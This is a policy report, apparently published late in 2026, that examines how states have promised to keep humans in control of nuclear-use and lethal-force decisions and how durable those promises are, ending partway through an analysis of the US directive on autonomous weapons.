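# Which decisions states have formally reserved for humans, and whether the reservations hold

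## What does it mean for a state to reserve a decision for humans?

Armed forces now use software at almost every step of finding and attacking a target, and some weapons need no person once someone has switched them on. Some states have responded by saying in writing that a person must make certain decisions. This report calls those decisions reserved decisions and the written commitments reservations. (Treaty lawyers use "reservation" for a state's exclusion of a clause it does not accept.) Most reservations concern either nuclear weapons or the use of lethal force with conventional ones. In February 2026, for example, India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, quotes the statement in its factsheet *“Human in the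 Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

India's promise is nine words long, and many others are not much longer. But an attack involves many people and machines doing different jobs in sequence, and a short promise may cover only one of those jobs.

### Why states make these promises

One legal reason to reserve a decision for humans is that the law of war places its duties on people, such as the duty to tell civilians from fighters, and a court can try a commander but not a program. Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for a decision to use force. Autonomy can make that responsibility hard to assign. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives,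 the tanks have scattered, and the drones search for them one by one. If one of their attacks then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

Governments also fear an accidental war. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. Machine learning does not obviously remove this danger, because there have been few nuclear crises for a system to learn from. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this concern as common. The paper also quotes the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said in 2024 that replacing a human in a nuclear decision is "currently impractical" because nobody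 has fully studied the technology. A state that keeps people in charge only because the technology is not ready has a reason to reconsider when it improves.

A public promise to reserve the launch decision for humans is also meant to reassure rivals. A government that believes its opponent's computers might launch missiles has more reason to keep its own missiles ready to launch at short notice. Britain made this promise in 2022 and urged the other nuclear-armed states to do the same. Such a promise only reassures rivals who believe it, however, and Su and colleagues expect the prospect of strategic advantage to keep leading states to use more AI in their nuclear systems.

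Finally, many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. The US government responded to such concerns in a 2018 paper, arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is a serious reply to worries about error, but it does not address the objection that a person should have to make the choice, and be able to refuse, however accurate the weapon is.

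### One attack in five stages

An attack can be split into five stages: detect, interpret, recommend, authorise and execute. Militaries divide the work in various ways and call the whole sequence the kill chain.

In an invented example of a strike, a drone films a road junction for six hours, and software picks out a truck carrying a well-drilling rig with a long metal frame (detect). A second program compares the frame with stored images and wrongly labels the truck a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 88 per cent (interpret). A planning tool ranks the truck third on a list of forty possible targets, pairs it with an aircraft already in the area and estimates that no civilians are close by (recommend). A major reads the entry and clicks "approve" (authorise). The aircraft releases a missile, which steers itself onto the truck (execute).

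Suppose the major's army has a rule that no strike may go ahead without human authorisation. The army followed the rule, but the rule did not require anyone to watch the footage, ask what else the frame might be, or check which vehicles the software had passed over. It also does not specify what the missile may do if the truck drives off and a similar one parks in its place. The mistake occurred at the interpretation stage, and the major could have caught it only by doing more than the rule required. An army whose analysts did all of the earlier work by hand would satisfy the same rule just as fully.

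Nuclear decisions follow a similar pattern. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, discussion of AI in NC3 has focused on warning, targeting and decision support. Most of that work comes before a leader authorises anything.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

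The usual terms describe the person's role in the system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person has chosen or approved the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to choose, approve or stop the action.

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, sorts weapons along similar lines. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. That includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the department calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon, which the Congressional Research Service matches with "human in the loop", attacks only targets that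 an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon keeps a human "in the loop" because the operator decides what to attack. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets, choose when to fire and guide itself on the final approach. The operator can also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model wherever it appears.

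The same hardware can also move between categories. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. A commander could reverse that choice with an order, without changing how the drone looks from outside.

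The software that misled the major in the invented strike was a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. The strike involved no autonomous weapon. This distinction matters legally because the Department of Defense exempts systems that are not weapon systems from its directive, so a program that only produces a list of targets appears to fall outside it.

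Some analysts want to move that boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which selects targets and directs drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, because the lethal choice happens in the software, not the drone. The argument is persuasive for software that sends its choices straight to a weapon, but less so in the major's case. The proposed definition still requires that there be no "further intervention by a human operator", so a program that waits for a click would probably fall outside it, even though CSIS also wants to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

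### Four questions to ask of any reservation

A reservation may bind a ministry, a whole government or nobody in particular. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", they were recording a shared view, not giving an order to any part of either government. A rule for the armed forces may not cover an intelligence agency that flies its own drones.

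Reservations differ in which stages of a decision they cover. Wording such as "the decision to use" suggests authorisation. Some reservations go further. For example, a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France includes actions "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, but Su and colleagues found that states had not yet fully specified which actions those are.

A decision reserved for humans could belong to a president, a major or a sergeant. India has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, which is much more specific than saying the decision is "under human control". The person may also have acted long before the attack. Under predelegation, a leader authorises subordinates in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions, without a new order.

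A person might count as acting merely by failing to press a stop button in time, or only after studying the evidence and considering alternatives, with the freedom to refuse. "Human control" could mean either, and Su and colleagues warn that each country has its own understanding of the phrase. They summarise a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general that gives a fuller definition based on states' views. Under that definition, operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, room to exercise judgement, the power to limit targets, area and duration, and a way to switch the system off. By that standard, the major, who saw a label and a score, did not have much control.

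### How hard each kind of promise is to undo

States have reserved decisions for humans in different kinds of document, which the table lists from hardest to easiest to undo. The rows on memoranda and directives follow American practice, which differs from that of other states.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Must anyone announce the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All parties together can amend it; one state can leave on the treaty's terms | Yes, usually months ahead, to the other parties |
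| Statute | The legislature, in the US normally with the president's signature | Yes, the new law is public |
| Presidential memorandum | The president alone | No general duty, and parts may be secret |
| Ministry directive | The minister or a deputy | Depends on national law |
| National report | The government, in its next report | No |
| Joint statement | All signatories can rewrite it; any one can stop honouring it | No |
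| UN General Assembly resolution | The Assembly, by a new vote; any state can disregard it | Votes are public, but a state need not announce a change of policy |

A party that wants to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. No reservation of a decision for humans yet has that kind of protection against withdrawal. States have discussed autonomous weapons in a UN forum since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, partly because they disagree about what counts as one of these weapons.

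A statute is the next best option, but its wording can be weak. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Repealing that policy takes another act of Congress, but "should not compromise" is softer than a ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would also write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the draft's path through the full Congress as uncertain.

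A president can replace a memorandum in far less time. Donald Trump used one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to rescind and replace Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The new memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so outsiders cannot read everything that replaced the old text.

A document that is easier to change is not always easier to change quietly. A deputy secretary approved the current version of the Pentagon's directive in 2023, cancelling the 2012 text, and the public learned of it from a Department of Defense press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Congress has since required the secretary to notify its defence committees of any change within 30 days and to give reasons. No comparable general duty applies to a president's memorandum, so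 the directive may be harder to change quietly, even though the memorandum stands higher in the table.

The last three rows are ordered more by politics than by law, because a government can abandon any of these reservations by not repeating it. The United States restated its nuclear promise in a national report of May 2026. If the next report omits that sentence, other governments will have to guess whether the policy changed or the sentence was cut to save space.

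### Three ways a reservation can fail

A state can repeal a reservation, as when the major's army deletes its rule on human authorisation, or reword it. For example, "A person must authorise each strike" might become "personnel must exercise appropriate judgement over strikes", which an officer could satisfy by approving a whole day's attacks at once. Repeal and rewording are both formal changes, and anyone who can obtain the old and new texts can compare them.

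The remaining way is a change in practice, where the text stays the same but the decision passes to someone or something else. The major's list grows from forty targets to four hundred, while the time for each falls from ten minutes to twenty seconds. The analysts who used to check the footage move to other work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the major less likely to stop at the truck with the metal frame. Nobody has to sign anything, and none of the announcement duties in the table would apply. Even a treaty would not prevent this change unless the parties had also agreed how much time and information the major must have.

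## What have nuclear-armed states promised about nuclear use?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it does. Seven of them have formally said that people should keep control over nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. An early proposal came in January 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That rule covers only authorisation, one of the five stages of an attack (detect, interpret, recommend, authorise and execute). Some governments have since promised more.

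The table lists the statements by date, as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The last column is an interpretation, because the governments have not specified which stages they meant.

| Date | Who | Where | Wording | Stages apparently covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Authorise, perhaps others |
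| August 2022 | US, Britain, France | Joint paper for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | All five, where "critical" |
| October 2022 | US | Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | All five, where "critical" |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states, including the US, Britain, France and Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Repeats the August 2022 phrase and calls such control "especially crucial" | All five, where "critical" |
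| November 2024 | US and China | Biden–Xi statement | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorise |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execute |
| After December 2024 | Pakistan | Submission to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Authorise |
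| November 2025 | China | Arms control white paper | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | Speech in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Authorise, perhaps others |
| Before the 2026 NPT conference | France | National report | Refers back to the August 2022 promise | All five, where "critical" |
| By April 2026 | Russia | National report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
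| May 2026 | US | National report | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | All five, less precisely |

Several of these documents come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's members hold periodic review conferences, and in 2010 they called on one another to submit national reports. Governments now use these reports to restate their nuclear policies.

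### What "informing and executing" covers

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" a decision plausibly includes detecting a launch, working out what the data mean and recommending a response. "Executing" it means carrying out the order. The three governments took for granted that a person would make the decision itself.

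The 1983 false alarm shows why the first half of the phrase matters. Petrov, the officer on duty, had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant. If a program had done that job, a promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons would still have held, because Soviet leaders would still have chosen whether to fire. But they would have based that choice on a report that American missiles were on their way. Under the 2022 wording, Petrov's work looks like an action critical to informing the decision, so a person would have to stay involved in it.

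A witness similarly argued in evidence to the UK Parliament that human control over the use of nuclear weapons is not enough unless the information behind the decision is also sound.

However, the three governments did not define "critical", so a government could decide that sorting satellite images is routine support. "Involvement" could mean anything from checking every image to reading a summary. The governments also did not exclude AI from any stage, as long as people remain in control and involved.

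US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, already uses AI for work that may fall under "informing". In a July 2026 speech, published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quoted the command's head as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and enabled "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". The United States may still be keeping its promise, since the command also has non-nuclear duties and analysts may check what the software produces. But the value of the promise depends on what those analysts do, and it contains no standard for their work.

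In the joint paper, the three governments also endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Although this commitment does not mention AI, it is relevant because a president who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is in the loop but has little chance to question it. The joint paper says that a person should decide, and it comes closer than any other text in the table to saying how. But it sets no minimum time, and an incoming missile's flight time may leave very little.

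In October 2022 the Biden administration put a similar sentence into its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. According to a former official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the drafters and the leaders who approved the review wanted it to address AI because researchers had been debating the subject for several years. The sentence appears in a passage on unintended escalation and also covers decisions to end nuclear use, which none of the other states in the table mentions. A leader trying to stop a nuclear war would depend on the same sensors, software and communications as one starting it.

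American officials have sometimes described their own promise more narrowly than its text. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department urged China and Russia to match what Washington, London and Paris had said. He summarised the commitment, in remarks carried by the news platform Nordot, as "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." Those words cover only authorisation, so a government that repeated them would have promised much less than the three governments did in 2022.

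### How the phrase spread beyond the three governments

The United States tried to get other countries to endorse the broad wording. In February 2023 it published a draft of the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the sentence on "human control and involvement". It removed the sentence before opening the final version for endorsement in November. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, attribute the deletion to US consultations with allies, which had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

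It is unclear which allies had doubts, or why. Britain and France had accepted the same words the year before, so the doubts may have come from other countries, or may have been about putting a nuclear promise in a general document on military AI. The American promise still stood in the Nuclear Posture Review and the joint paper after the deletion, but the declaration that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024 contained no sentence on nuclear decisions.

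The 2022 phrase reappeared almost word for word in the Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. Su and colleagues count more than 60 countries that endorsed the Blueprint. Four of them, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Pakistan's endorsement went further than what it later wrote to the UN, which mentioned only "employment decisions". The other countries have no nuclear weapons, so most of them were endorsing a rule for other states.

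China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on a narrower promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. China does not necessarily reject the Blueprint's broader promise, because the Blueprint covers military AI in general and China may have objected to another part of it.

### Promises about the decision itself

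Both governments recorded the Biden–Xi statement, which gives it an advantage over a unilateral promise. China's foreign ministry used the same phrase about human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" in its own account of the meeting. But the statement is very short, and the two leaders did not say what either country would do differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with the statement. The report adds that China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine-launched missile test in July 2026, a sign that the two countries still lack much simpler ways of reassuring each other.

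Some analysts doubt that the statement required either side to give anything up. New Paradigms Forum's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit", on the grounds that national leaders were never likely to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. The criticism is fair with respect to authorisation, since leaders have strong reasons to keep that power. Even an easy promise may reassure a rival, but if leaders would have kept the decision anyway, promises about the stages they are tempted to automate are more useful.

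India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", may be slightly broader than the American and Chinese one, because it could include decisions to move warheads or raise alert levels as well as decisions to fire. Pakistan's statement is weaker because it supports a principle without saying that Pakistan's own forces follow it. Its government wrote that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, that Pakistan supports the principle and that all nuclear-weapon states should endorse it.

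The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promises human "political" control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", which includes peacetime. This differs from other states' promises, which concern the decision to use the weapons. "Political" indicates that elected leaders should be in charge, not officers or officials. The ministry made the promise "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it expected that AI might enter those systems, but it set no limit on how much.

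A Conservative government published the British wording, and ministers in the Labour government that followed have repeated it almost word for word. Luke Pollard did so in a parliamentary answer covered in UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. Lord Coaker did the same in an exchange reported in UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, and said that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. The Ministry of Defence did not disclose any specific projects, so Parliament does not know what software the promise has to cover.

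China's white paper is less clear. The government wrote that people must take "ultimate responsibility", and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The sentence, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, does not mention nuclear weapons, although the white paper covers nuclear policy among other things. "Ultimate responsibility" might mean that a person decides, or only that a person answers for the result. The stated purpose of preventing unauthorised actions covers a launch that no leader ordered, but not a valid order that a leader gives after software has misread the evidence.

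Russia was the last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make such a statement. According to *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter essay published shortly before that year's NPT conference, Russia's national report said that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that decisive human involvement remains "an absolute constant" whatever happens in technology. The essay's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind. The report's wording is firmer than that of Russia's missile commander, who said in 2024 that replacing people was "currently impractical".

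The Russian text promises "strict oversight" by the country's leaders in one English translation and "strict control" in another. The difference matters because oversight suggests watching, while control suggests directing. In its December 2024 comments to the UN, Russia opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements because international law does not define them. It then used "human involvement" to describe its own nuclear policy. Russia seems willing to apply undefined terms to itself when it can decide what they mean, but not to let other states hold it to them.

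The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea on keeping humans in control of nuclear use. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain who controls them. North Korea displays its weapons openly, so it does not have that difficulty. The lack of a statement is not evidence that either country plans to let machines decide, but it leaves their rivals without a formal assurance that humans will.

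### How the American wording has changed

The United States has restated its promise more often than any other state, so its versions can be compared. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review called for a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, the Trump administration's national report of May 2026 calls for a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions, without the words "all actions critical to". The newer sentence includes the phrase "in all cases", but so does the 2022 review as ChinaTalk quotes it.

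Suppose there are ten steps between a satellite's first signal and the president's briefing, and four of them are critical. The 2022 text calls for a person at each of those four. Under the 2026 text, one person who reads the finished briefing before passing it on might be enough, because that person is in the loop "for informing" the president.

The change can also be read as closing a loophole, since "critical" allowed the government to leave people out of any step it considered unimportant. In practice, the first reading seems more likely to matter, because no government can put a person at every step of automated data processing. A promise that covers "informing" as a whole will probably come to mean that someone is involved somewhere, whereas the 2022 text at least required officials to ask which steps were critical.

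The drafters may not have intended any of this. A national report summarises policy, so someone may have just shortened a long sentence. The Arms Control Association describes the 2026 text as a reaffirmation. If the administration had wanted to drop the promise about warning and analysis, it could have deleted "informing" and kept "executing".

Another American version is a White House rule, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), that forbids executive agencies to use AI intended to remove a human in the loop "for actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The wording includes "critical" but not "all". The rule has more force than a sentence in a report because it restricts what agencies may do, but the word "intended" narrows it. An agency could install a program to help its analysts and find a year later that they approve whatever the program's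 output is, without ever having intended to remove anyone.

Congress took a narrower approach in section 1638. Its phrase "in execution of decisions by the President" applies after the president has decided. Someone must still act to carry out the order, but Congress did not mention the warning and advice that come first. The section also concerns only artificial intelligence. An automatic launch system that follows fixed rules, with no machine learning in it, could remove people from execution without clearly falling under the section, depending on what counts as AI. The Biden–Xi phrase would cover that system, because it calls for human control whatever the machine. (The statutory ban that the Senate committee approved in June 2026 would also apply only to AI.)

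The next American statement on human control may come from a Nuclear Strategy Review now under way. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance on nuclear use, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. If the review produces a public document, its sentence on human control will show whether the shorter wording of May 2026 was an accident.

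### Resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had sponsored. Alongside several requests, the Assembly made one demand, for "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states eliminate the weapons. This wording is at least as broad as "informing and executing", because it applies to the systems themselves and has no exception for actions that are not critical.

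The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked that the policies put human control into practice as well as affirm it, and invited governments to report on how they do so, without prejudice to national security. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures. None of this is legally binding, but a government that followed it would have to explain what its promise means in practice, and none of the statements in the table does that.

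The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted yes. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France said that the resolution did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. The Assembly did mention benefits only for disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons, and better software might help people recognise a false alarm. But a demand for human control does not forbid such software, and the three governments had already promised in 2022 to keep human control over the same work. Their objection therefore helps explain why they disliked the resolution, but it is a weaker explanation of why they could not accept its main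 demand.

Russia argued that the Assembly should not discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan complained that the text dealt only with command systems and overlooked other ways AI could raise nuclear risks, which is an argument for a broader resolution. It also objected that the Assembly had ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose. Such differences would make any common standard hard to write.

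RSIS suspects that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. This fits the record, since all but two of the nuclear-armed states had endorsed human control in some form by the spring of 2026, but none had voted for a text in which other states asked them to explain it. The vote suggests that they want to decide for themselves how their promises are worded and interpreted. It does not show that any of them has abandoned its promise.

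The resolution could mislead readers about the American position, because the Assembly attributed the phrase "informing and executing" only to France and Britain and mentioned the United States only in connection with the Biden–Xi statement. The United States had helped write the phrase in 2022 and used it again in its national report five months after the vote.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether that session has produced a follow-up resolution.

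### The treaty conferences of 2026

The NPT review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 looked like a good opportunity to agree on human control over nuclear use. Russia had just joined the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states in publicly supporting it. Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that campaigns for disarmament, had all asked for action. *Messages from Moscow* described the issue as a possible area of agreement at a conference that few expected to succeed.

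The NPT Review Conference ended without consensus. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the failure "not surprising" (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons at all. The five states' statements therefore remain in separate documents. The Arms Control Association also knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

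The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons outright for the 75 countries that have ratified it. On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, these countries called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, quotes the treaty countries' warning about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". The Biden–Xi statement leaves out early warning, the stage at which Petrov worked.

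## What have states promised about lethal force with conventional weapons?

Governments have promised less about conventional weapons than about nuclear ones. They use conventional weapons routinely, many already rely on automatic air defences, and some expect autonomy to give them an advantage in future wars. The major military powers generally accept that people should stay involved in the use of force, but they have mostly avoided promising that a person will approve each attack.

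The most detailed policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and replaced with a longer version in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, no other country had published such a detailed policy when the first version came out.

### What the American directive requires

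The Department of Defense's central rule is the same in both versions. Weapons with autonomous functions must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

The rule concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it if people are able to exercise judgement at some point in using it. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgement, whose, and when. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems, for example, have an automatic mode for attacks in which missiles arrive too fast for a person to pick targets. An operator switches the mode on, and the computer then selects the targets. Under the directive, the operator's decision to switch it on can be an appropriate level of judgement.

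Just Security reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That flexibility makes sense for air defence, where a crew that had to approve every shot might not survive. But the phrase also applies to a weapon that searches a town for fighters, where there may be plenty of time to ask a person.

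The directive does not require a human in the loop, although the Congressional Research Service has noted that news reports commonly say it does. Semi-autonomous weapons need an operator to select their targets, but the department also sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which do not need one. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

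Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The department has not confirmed this. Even if it is true, it means only that officials have not yet approved such a weapon.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The first review also requires approval from the under secretary for research, and the second from the under secretary for acquisition.

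The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request more input from an operator. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially.

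Many weapons are exempt from this process, and the 2023 version added more exemptions. The table compares that version with the 2012 text, which the Department of Defense amended in 2017 only to update titles and references.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt | Exempt if they have no mode intended to be autonomous |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack | Exempt unless they select humans as targets | Exempt if they select equipment as targets; for bases, the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
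| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Need review | Exempt if they select equipment as targets |
| Non-lethal weapons such as jammers, used against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Limits on an attack that reviewers must check | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers everything except the legal review | Lists no exception for the legal review |

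The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may be the most important change. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies and an automatic cannon. If it came across enemy tanks, it could fire on them even if no senior official had approved the weapon, as long as it did not target people. Tanks usually have people inside, and the department has not explained how the distinction between people and equipment applies to them.

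The change to networked defence also loosens human supervision, because the supervisor no longer has to be near the weapon. Breaking Defense concludes that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. That conclusion may go too far, because the department defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that regularly lost touch with its supervisor might therefore not qualify for the exemption, but the department has not said how reliable the connection must be. Automatic defences have already proved dangerous, as when Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

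The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause makes no exception for legal review, but that probably changes little. The waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, and another part of the directive requires the armed services to have lawyers review every such weapon.

Outsiders do not know whether the senior review has ever stopped or approved a weapon, so they can't easily judge how much it restrains anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

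The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, and Horowitz said that it does not cover early research or field experiments. As Human Rights Watch points out, it binds only the Department of Defense, so the CIA, which has used armed drones, does not have to follow it.

Both versions also exclude cyber operations. Suppose a program enters an enemy's power grid, identifies the substations that supply a military headquarters, and shuts them down without a human approving the targets. A hospital on the same line loses power and patients die. This directive would require no senior review of the program, though it would normally require two for an autonomous missile aimed at the same substations. Other military rules and the law of war may still restrict the program.

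Human Rights Watch also objected to changes of wording in 2023. The department deleted several uses of the word "control", which American diplomats had repeatedly opposed in international talks. An official said the word had raised questions about how "control" differed from "judgment". The department did keep one important use of it, in the rule that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator retains control over the selection of targets. A change to the testing standard may be more worrying. In 2012 tests had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now they have to give "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording describes more accurately what testing can do, but it also sets an easier standard to meet.

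### What happens when a tank formation scatters

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group" instead of individual targets. The department did not define this phrase in 2012, but in 2023 it specified that a particular tank formation qualifies and a type of tank does not.

An example in Just Security tests this definition. A drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the drones are clearly semi-autonomous weapons because an operator has selected a particular formation. The case is harder by the time they arrive, because the tanks have scattered.

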